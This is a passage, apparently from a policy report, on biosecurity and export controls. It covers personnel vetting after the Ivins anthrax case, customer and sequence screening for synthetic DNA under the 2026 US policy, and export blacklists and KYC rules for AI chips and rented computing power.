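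The FBI's records check was not designed to find this kind of information. Ivins had no criminal convictions, and his years of outpatient treatment did not count as commitment to an institution. He kept working with anthrax for years after the 2002 law took effect, so he must have passed the new check too.

The panel examined his life already knowing that the FBI blamed him for the letters. Its study had no comparison group of other scientists with troubling psychiatric records, most of whom have presumably never attacked anyone. The stalking and burglaries are stronger grounds for refusing access than a diagnosis would be, because they were deliberate acts against other people.

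### Can a reliability programme find the next one?

The American nuclear and chemical weapons programmes already had more intrusive vetting. Their personnel reliability programmes may use background investigations, psychological evaluations, polygraphs, drug tests, credit checks and continuing observation by supervisors. After Ivins's death, the government asked NSABB whether all select agent laboratories needed similar programmes.

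NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a mandatory national programme. It found very little evidence that the additional assessments could identify insider threats, people who might misuse their authorised access. The board expected the insider threat to be small and feared that heavy vetting would drive talented scientists into other fields or abroad. It also warned that isolating select agent researchers from their colleagues might increase the danger. Most of the organisms occur in nature, so even perfect control of laboratory staff would leave other sources.

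Such tests have the same false-alarm problem as exclusion lists. Suppose that one of the 8,902 approved people will someday attempt an attack, and a psychological test detects 90 per cent of future attackers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 445 harmless scientists and still have a one in ten chance of missing the attacker. These error rates are invented, and a real test would probably do worse. Nobody can measure the real detection rate, because that would require testing many known attackers, and the United States has had perhaps one.

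The strongest counterargument is that a reliability programme can be useful without predicting mass murder. Drug abuse, threats and severe personal crises are much more common than bioterrorism, and colleagues can observe them. An institution can suspend someone's access while it investigates, without deciding that the person is a terrorist. This only works if people report what they see. Scientists who expect to lose their careers for seeking psychiatric help may avoid treatment or hide it, and the institution would then know less than before.

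NSABB preferred to rely on vigilant colleagues and engaged local leaders. It also recommended shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk, since the same controls applied to organisms of very different danger. In 2012 the government took up part of this advice by creating Tier 1 for the highest-risk agents. It also made suitability assessments compulsory for those agents, but left each institution to design its own. People who know the scientist therefore make the judgement, although they may also be his friends or depend on his grants.

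Some scientists considered the existing system sufficient. In *Bioterrorism*, an editorial on the lessons of the anthrax letters, Imperiale and Casadevall (2011) called the oversight of life science research "functional and robust". That description is fair for ordinary research but hard to reconcile with the behavioural panel's account of Ivins's career.

### The cost to research

Scientists had worried from the start that the laws would slow work on vaccines and treatments. *Pathogen Security* describes Casadevall and Relman's suggestion that the rules could thereby leave society more vulnerable to disease. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such harm in research on anthrax and Ebola virus published before and after 2002, using research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not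 a select agent, as a control.

The field grew by most measures, as more papers appeared each year, more new authors entered, and more institutions collaborated. Joint work between American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola virus but decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Authors left select agent research at a higher rate after 2002, a change that Dias and colleagues did not find for *Klebsiella*.

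The largest change was that each paper required roughly two to five times as much research money as before, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that $1 million had paid for an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. That is a rise from about $59,000 to $333,000 a paper.

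The laws probably caused only part of this increase. The government also spent heavily on biodefence after the letters, and some of that money paid for new buildings and drug development, which produce few papers. If a field's funding rose tenfold while its output doubled, each paper would cost five times as much even if the rules had not changed. The new laws also imposed security and inventory requirements alongside the personnel checks, so the study can't isolate the cost of vetting.

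Delays are easier to attribute to the vetting itself, and they were worst at the beginning. The FBI had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003. By June 2004 it had cut the backlog to 401, and it then routinely finished a check within 45 days. A permanent employee can tolerate that wait every few years, but it is a larger obstacle for a visiting scientist or a student on a short project. Officials can speed up a check for good cause.

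### Clean records and future intent

A fingerprint-based records check can show that an applicant is not hiding a recorded conviction behind a false name, and that the databases contain no legal reason to refuse him. Missing records weaken even this assurance, as they do in checks on gun buyers. The check also makes it harder for someone like Harris to get dangerous organisms from a supplier. These benefits are worthwhile for a check that leads to about 18 refusals a year.

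A background check cannot identify a scientist who plans an attack but has told nobody, and an honest scientist may change after approval. More frequent checks would catch that change only if it left a record, such as an arrest. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening.

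Laboratories can reduce the danger by limiting what an approved person can do alone, which does not require predicting anyone's behaviour. Under a two-person rule, nobody handles the most dangerous organisms without a colleague present. Such a rule would have addressed the late nights Ivins spent working alone, which were part of the FBI's case against him. But it needs extra staff and exposes a second person to any accident, and it fails if the two conspire or the second pays no attention. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* reported a general lack of support for the idea among experts NSABB consulted in 2009. Current regulations do not require a two-person rule, but for Tier 1 agents they require laboratories to restrict work outside normal hours to people with specific permission, which a trusted senior scientist could probably get.

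## Screening customers who order synthetic DNA

The select agent rules control organisms that laboratories already hold, but scientists can also order genetic material. The customer sends a genetic sequence as a text file, and a company builds the matching DNA and ships it. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the same technology could recreate a pathogen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the screening that followed as a series of reactions by government and industry.

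A company that makes DNA to order is a useful control point because it sees both the sequence and the customer before the molecule exists. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and that a few companies and countries dominate the production of complex genes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more cautious. In comments reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), she pointed out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without building it from scratch. Screening can therefore close off a convenient source but not every source. Even with the DNA in hand, making a working pathogen takes skill and equipment.

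### What the customer orders, and who the customer is

Companies run two checks. Sequence screening compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags any "sequence of concern" that could help someone make a dangerous agent. Customer screening establishes who is ordering the DNA and why.

Neither sequence checks nor customer checks are enough alone. A vaccine developer and an attacker might order the same viral gene, and software that checks only the sequence can't distinguish between them. A company that relied on customer checks alone would have to vet every buyer of harmless DNA as thoroughly as a buyer of dangerous DNA. Most screening rules therefore use the sequence to decide how closely to examine the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares an international standard, British guidance, an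 industry protocol and the 2024 American rules, and finds that they agree on this tiered approach.

Customers must first prove their identity. The company must also link each customer to an institution, because the real buyer is usually a university or a firm. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* describes an industry protocol under which companies supply genes from regulated pathogens only to government, academic, non-profit or industrial laboratories that demonstrably do legitimate research. The check therefore works as an allow list for the riskiest orders, although each company has to compile its own.

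The company then checks the customer against sanctions lists and other government watchlists. It needs a second identifier to confirm a name match, as Sergio Ramirez's experience at the car dealership showed. These lists probably include few of the people who would misuse synthetic DNA, since a scientist planning his first attack is unlikely to be on one.

If the order contains a sequence of concern, the company must also establish that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Useful evidence includes publications in the field, a description of the project, and approval from the institution's biosafety officer, who oversees work with hazardous organisms. Companies sometimes contact that officer directly. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that the US health department, in its guidance, asks customers to declare sequences of concern and supply proof of legitimacy when they order.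 This spares honest researchers some of the delay, but the company still has to screen the sequence because a customer can leave out the declaration.

An employee reviews the evidence and decides whether to fill the order, hold it or refuse it. If the order still looks suspicious, the company should report it to the authorities. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that companies detect suspicious orders and governments find out whether a dangerous person is behind them. A company can't search a customer's home or question their colleagues, so a refusal without a report may leave the customer free to try elsewhere.

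If a dangerous sequence turns up after a sale, investigators can use records to find out who ordered it. Records of the sale don't identify anyone the customer later passes the material to, so the health department's guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends verifying each recipient of a sequence of concern and recording each transfer.

### The rules in late 2026

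Companies in the United States began screening largely by agreement among themselves. In 2009 five large producers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and wrote a common protocol for screening, record-keeping, refusals and reporting. The IGSC had 23 members by 2022, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A company had to show that it could screen orders before joining, but the IGSC did not require later tests. The health department's 2010 guidance was also voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

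In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy tried to use research funding to enforce screening. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework's rules. On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. Mackelprang (2025) made recommendations for the revision in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, urging the government to require an outside assessment of each supplier's sequence screening by January 2026.

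The replacement arrived 15 months late, and the status of the old rules was confusing in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the 2024 framework as scrapped. But Ram (2026) wrote in early October, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that the framework's stricter second phase would begin on 13 October. From that date, companies were to look for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those that resembled a listed organism. The government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

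On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes its main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a NIST-verified screener. They must also establish their customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST's tests of screeners and suppliers will replace the previous reliance on companies' own assurances.

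A researcher who breaks the rules may lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. That gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, if NIST can prepare in time. NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told reporters that the money was uncertain, although he called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

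Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. A supplier that serves customers both inside and outside the policy may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that a determined actor could exploit the 50-nucleotide threshold, as 王 reported.

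Two bills in Congress would cover private buyers too. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Gammack supports the Senate bill and praises California for considering a similar law, although he would prefer one national standard.

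GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Supporting the proposal is easier for them because most of the burden would fall on DNA companies instead of AI developers, according to ChinaTalk. Many DNA companies also want the proposal, and the uneven burden is not a reason to reject it.

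The guidance from Britain's science department is voluntary. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create legal duties across the European Union but is not yet law. The standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) asks producers to screen sequences and check that customers who order sequences of concern are legitimate. It covers DNA but not RNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that this is an important gap because many dangerous viruses have RNA genomes.

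| Rule | Who must follow it | Binding in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium protocol | Member companies | Only as a condition of membership |
| ISO standard | Companies that adopt it | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| UK guidance | Companies and customers in the UK | No |
| US national policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | Yes, as a funding condition phased in to October 2027 |
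| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Companies selling in the US | No, still bills |
| EU Biotech Act | Companies selling in the EU | No, still a proposal |
| Export control laws | Companies shipping controlled sequences abroad | Yes, in more than 50 countries |

Export controls have been the main means of enforcement in most countries. They punish companies caught shipping dangerous material abroad without a licence, so they offer little protection against a domestic customer.

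American rules may still influence foreign companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that suppliers abroad will adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This is plausible for a large exporter, but a company with no federally funded American customers would lose nothing by ignoring the policy. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks on AI.

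### How much of the market screens

According to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, members of the industry consortium hold an estimated 80 per cent of the global market, so about one in five orders probably goes unscreened. This inference is rough, because some companies outside the consortium also screen and membership doesn't guarantee good screening. Independent tests have found that many providers shipped orders they should have questioned.

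Market share also understates the importance of small companies, because a refused customer needs only one willing supplier, which may account for a tiny fraction of world sales. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) found that some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money, which lets them undercut companies that screen.

IFP nevertheless argues that screening by about 80 per cent of companies could meaningfully reduce the risk, provided that an attacker can't tell which companies screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set similar targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests.

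Suppose that an attacker picks companies at random, that 80 per cent of them screen, and that 90 per cent of those would stop him. The chance that his first order fails is then 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 per cent. If he keeps trying,

expected refusals before an order succeeds = p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of refusal each time. At 72 per cent, he would meet about 2.6 refusals on average. If the companies simply cancel his orders, the refusals only delay him. If they report him and the police follow up quickly, investigators have two or three chances to find him before he succeeds. Some attackers would presumably not take that risk at all.

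The new American policy may reduce this uncertainty. The health department will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Universities need the list to comply, but it also narrows an attacker's search, because any company that doesn't screen will be missing from it. Some unlisted companies will also screen, so the attacker would still have to guess which ones don't. A law covering every supplier would largely remove the problem within the United States.

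### What customer checks cost, and how accurate they are

Most of the cost comes from people, because software can compare a sequence with a database cheaply. Companies and scientists who commented on the American guidance told officials that experts' reviews of false alarms were the largest expense. Roughly,

average cost per order = automated check + (share flagged × cost of expert review)

If the automated check cost $1 per order, 3 per cent of orders were flagged and each review cost $100 (all invented figures), screening would cost an average of $4 per order. Halving the number of flags would reduce that to $2.50. DNA keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed screening cost takes up a growing share of the price. A $4 cost is 4 per cent of a $100 order but 20 per cent of a $20 one. Even so, most commenters did not call screening an undue burden.

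AI could make reviews cheaper. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with human experts at reviewing profiles of life scientists from around the world. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to databases of publications and sanctions, raised the right flags 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for the humans. Its sources were at least as good, it reported them at least as faithfully, and it cost about a tenth as much. In the invented example, that saving would lower the average cost of an order from $4 to $1.30.

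The sample was only 41 cases, however. If the cases were independent, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent, so the study can't show that the model and the experts are equally accurate. Current practice is also a concern, since the experts got roughly one judgement in nine wrong. At that rate, a company that reviews a thousand flagged orders would make about 110 mistakes, although many might not affect the final decision.

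Two companies can judge the same customer differently without either making an obvious mistake. A new start-up with a rented laboratory and no publications may seem reasonable to one reviewer and alarming to another. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Langenkamp, 2025) calls for unambiguous criteria for a "legitimate customer" and a "legitimate use". Clearer criteria would make decisions more consistent and easier to appeal, but dishonest applicants would also know what evidence to prepare.

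### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA on the customer's own premises, so no outside company handles each order. The machines are useful where deliveries are slow. In 2026 the French company DNA Script signed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan, according to The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*. Its machine takes hours to produce short single strands, which are much shorter than a whole gene. IFP expects new methods and automation to make future machines more capable and more widely available.

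Checking the buyer of a DNA synthesizer only at the time of sale gives weak protection, because students and visiting researchers may use the machine afterwards and the laboratory may resell it. The manufacturer would need to authenticate users and screen each job, as a DNA synthesis company does with each order.

The new American policy requires DNA synthesis machines bought with federal life sciences money to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The machines may work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked. Langenkamp proposes a second tier of customer checks for laboratories that want to make sequences of concern, in which a biosafety authority would have to approve the intended use.

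These rules apply to new machines. Gronvall warned that the many synthesisers already in laboratories remain open to misuse, because the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them to. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to meet their 2030 targets, but they know of nobody working on the problem full-time.

### Approving customers in advance

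A researcher who studies a dangerous virus may have to prove their legitimacy to every company they order from. Some commenters on the American guidance suggested that the government could approve customers in advance, or keep a list of customers companies should refuse. A government list of approved customers would save companies repeated checks, but someone would have to run it, keep it current and take responsibility for mistakes.

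The screening system SecureDNA offers a decentralised version. A researcher asks their biosafety officer for an "exemption token" that covers particular genes or organisms. The officer approves it with a personal security key and a certificate from a higher authority, such as a national agency. Members of the laboratory can then attach the token to an order, along with a certificate proving their affiliation. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), the synthesis company ships the DNA only to the laboratory's registered address. The same token can authorise synthesis on a benchtop machine.

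A token that permits orders of DNA from a specific organism is better than a general "trusted customer" label because the permission doesn't extend to other organisms. The officer who approves the token also knows the laboratory. But the system depends on that officer's reliability, and a trusted insider could still obtain a token and misuse it, just as an approved scientist can misuse access to a pathogen collection.

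Small laboratories may struggle to take part because, unlike a university, a start-up, a community laboratory or a college in a poor country may not have a biosafety officer. SecureDNA's designers answer that such laboratories can buy biosafety vetting as a commercial service. That solves the problem for those who can afford it, but gives the vetting firm a financial reason to approve its clients. An authority that certifies these firms would need to audit their decisions.

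### Sharing refused orders

Companies could also tell one another whom they have refused. This would help stop dangerous customers who move from supplier to supplier, but it would also spread one company's mistakes to the others. Suppose that five companies each refuse 90 per cent of dangerous customers and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of harmless customers whose orders raise a flag. Each customer tries the companies in turn until one accepts the order. If the companies' errors are independent, the results are as follows:

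| Refused by all five companies | Each company decides alone | All follow the first company's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous customer | 59% | 90% |
| Harmless customer | 0.001% | 10% |

The figures are invented, and real errors are not independent. A small laboratory with no publications may look suspicious to every reviewer, so its chance of exclusion is already more than tiny. The benefit is also smaller if the refused customer returns under another identity or buys through a proxy. Even so, automatic refusal by every company is a harsh response to one company's judgement. It would be fairer for companies to treat a shared refusal as a reason for further review, and to tell the customer how to challenge it.

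Privacy is another objection. An order can reveal unpublished research or a firm's product plans, and even a mistaken refusal can damage a scientist's reputation. The companies could share only the customer's identity and the reason for refusal, and delete that information after a set time.

Competition law may also be an obstacle, because the companies are rivals and an agreement among them to turn away certain customers could look like an illegal boycott. Regularly sharing information about orders might also reveal who buys from whom. An independent body could reduce these risks by collecting reports and letting each company decide for itself whom to serve. One possible host is the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) mentions.

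The American policy instead requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An agency that receives reports from several companies can notice a pattern without any company seeing a competitor's data. It will also accumulate files on many scientists who did nothing wrong, because most flags are false alarms. Such a file can be hard to correct when the person doesn't know it exists, as the terrorist watchlist has shown.

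### How far DNA companies resemble AI services

DNA companies and AI services both deal mainly with honest customers they never meet. In both industries, a refused customer can go to a competitor, so a company with strict checks may lose business without stopping a determined actor. Both also face similar questions about sharing warning signs between companies.

A DNA company has several advantages over an AI service, however. It can hold a suspicious order for days while an expert makes enquiries, whereas an AI user expects an answer in seconds. The ordered sequence gives the company a fairly specific reason to investigate, while a question about viruses could come from a student, a novelist or an attacker. Most DNA customers belong to institutions that can vouch for them, whereas an AI service with millions of individual users can't ask a biosafety officer about each one. The DNA company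 also has to deliver to a physical address.

DNA synthesis companies and AI developers also keep different amounts of control once customers no longer need them. A manufacturer can build a benchtop synthesiser that blocks unauthorised jobs, although it can't easily fix machines it has already sold. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because users can easily copy the model and remove its safeguards.

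## Export blacklists, AI chips and rented computing power

A DNA company can often ask a university or a firm to vouch for a customer. Sellers of advanced computer chips have a harder job because their customers are themselves firms and may be hiding who owns them. The United States requires exporters to check the parties to a sale against several lists of refused companies and people. In November 2026 it also told chip sellers to find out who rents computing power from the data centres they supply.

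### Four lists of refused customers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods and maintains three of the four main lists. The Treasury maintains the fourth, the sanctions list that nearly kept Sergio Ramirez from getting a car.

| List | Who is on it | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies, institutions and people that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy | Obtain a licence, which BIS often refuses |
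| Denied Persons List | People and companies that have lost their export privileges, usually for breaking export law | Refuse any deal in goods under US export rules |
| Unverified List | Foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm | Obtain a signed statement from the customer and forgo the usual exemptions from licensing |
| Treasury sanctions list | People, companies and organisations under US sanctions | Refuse almost all business and freeze their property |

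The US Entity List is the most important export blacklist for AI chips. It dates from 1997 and by September 2025 included about 3,400 parties, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. It is slightly looser than a pure exclusion list because exporters may ask for permission to supply a listed company.

Before shipping, an exporter collects the names and addresses of the buyer, any middlemen, the recipient and the end user. It searches for each name in a combined government database or in commercial software, and an employee checks possible matches against the address and other details. If a match is real, the exporter must apply for a licence or drop the sale.

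Even when a search finds no match, BIS expects the exporter to notice "red flags", such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's business. Export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter who ignores an obvious warning can be as liable as one who knew the truth.

### Why companies are harder to identify than people

Companies are harder to blacklist than people, who keep the same birth date and fingerprints for life, because owners can create a new company within days and rename, sell or abandon the old one. In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List because so many suspicious companies had used them that listing each company was futile. An address is harder to change than a name, but honest companies in the same building then have to explain themselves to every American supplier.

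Even a company's nationality can be unclear. When the United States blacklisted several firms in South-East Asia over suspected chip smuggling, it described three of them as Malaysian. Malaysia's government replied that only two were, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

Subsidiaries are a larger problem. A listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed, and the exporter's search would find nothing. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to foreign companies that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds together the shares of several listed owners:

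listed ownership = share of listed owner 1 + share of listed owner 2 + …

If three listed companies own 20, 20 and 15 per cent of a firm, the rule applies because their stakes total 55 per cent, although none could control the firm alone. If one listed company owns 49 per cent and effectively runs the business, the rule doesn't apply. The Treasury has long used a similar test for its sanctions list. Under that test, if a sanctioned company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the sanctions also reach the third, even though the sanctioned company's indirect stake is only a quarter.

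Liu (2025) reported in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move* that the rule could affect tens of thousands of companies. That would make the real exclusion list several times longer than the published one. BIS would not publish the extra names, so each exporter would have to work them out from ownership records or pay a data company to do so.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule's restrictions will then return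 unless the bureau acts again. During the suspension, a listed company's subsidiary is restricted only if the bureau has listed it by name or the exporter knows the goods will go on to the parent.

Even when in force, the rule would not cover a business that its listed parent had sold outright. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and the following year Huawei sold its smartphone brand Honor to a consortium that included the Chinese government. Liu notes that the United States has never blacklisted Honor, and that a congressional report cited the sale as an example of restructuring that might be meant to get around the controls. Huawei also had a commercial reason to sell, since it could no longer get the parts to make the phones, and an ownership test can't show which motive was behind the sale.

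### An experiment with anonymous companies

An ownership rule works only if exporters can find out who the owners are. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily a customer can set up a company without revealing its real owner. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a new company and preferred confidentiality. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner, normally from a certified copy of a passport or similar document.

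Findley and his colleagues randomly varied which emails the firms received. Some of the supposed customers came from countries with little corruption, while others had backgrounds that should have suggested bribery or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork. Because of the random assignment, differences between the groups' replies should reflect the wording and the customer's profile.

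In 48 per cent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Obvious signs of risk often made little difference. Telling firms about the rules didn't make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

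The formula for repeated DNA orders suggests how little protection this provides. If 78 per cent of replies ask for some document or turn the customer away, he will receive about 3.5 such replies on average (0.78 ÷ 0.22) before finding a firm that asks for nothing, and sending the extra emails takes him almost no effort.

The experiment measured replies to emails, and the researchers did not buy the companies. Some firms might have asked for documents later, and the many that never replied may have been quietly refusing. The emails are also more than a decade old. But in a later experiment, *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers approached banks around the world on behalf of real shell companies (companies that exist legally but do little or no business), and the banks' responses also varied little with the customer's apparent risk. A chip seller should therefore be careful about treating a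 bank account as proof that someone has already checked the customer.

Governments have tried to solve the problem with registries of owners. Britain began to require company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report who owns them. An exporter dealing with an American middleman may therefore have no official source to consult.

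### How many chips get through

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Its analysts had to rely on press reports of particular deals and other indirect evidence. The estimate supports the claim that smuggling is substantial, but the range is too wide to show whether it is rising or falling.

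The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $40,000 a chip, a plausible price invented for this calculation, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year, which is within the think tank's range. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was no evidence of diversion.

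In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled suppliers about where servers would end up. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving actual or attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They did not charge the company.

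These cases involve false statements about the final customer, and most of the named buyers were not on any list. The prosecutions can deter others, but they are a poor guide to how much smuggling occurs, because nobody knows what share of it investigators detect. Few people were looking for it. According to the think tank, BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

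Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how slowly officials can update the lists. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, but the company says its business is legitimate and lawful. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list the next month, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A private list binds only the company that keeps it, so other sellers get no warning. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.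 Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

ETV Bharat also reports that some senators want the Commerce Department to track the chips themselves. Unlike checks on the buyer, tracking could reveal that a chip has left the approved building even if every document was convincing. It would not help against remote use, because a Chinese company can train a model on a chip in a Malaysian data centre without moving the chip.

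### From buying chips to renting them

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power run KYC checks on their largest customers. Providers would verify the identities of customers above a threshold set by the government, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would be high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Egan and Heim argued that renting gives a government better control than selling chips, because a provider can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses and can cut off access, which a seller cannot do once the chip has shipped.

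In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify every foreign customer, however small, and the people who owned or controlled it. They would have collected details including names, addresses, payment methods and internet addresses. To find out which customers were foreign, a provider would have had to question all of them. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Industry groups objected to the burden and warned that customers would move to foreign competitors. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions.

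Meanwhile, the rental market was growing in the countries around China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule from October 2023 required a licence to export such chips to any country if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was. The requirement covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance summarised in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But the rule did not expressly mention renting. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

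The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on direct sales to China, agreeing to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Its KYC conditions for these sales require applicants to describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote use and to list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Some sellers therefore had to ask about renters for the first time, but only for sales to China.

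### The rule of November 2026

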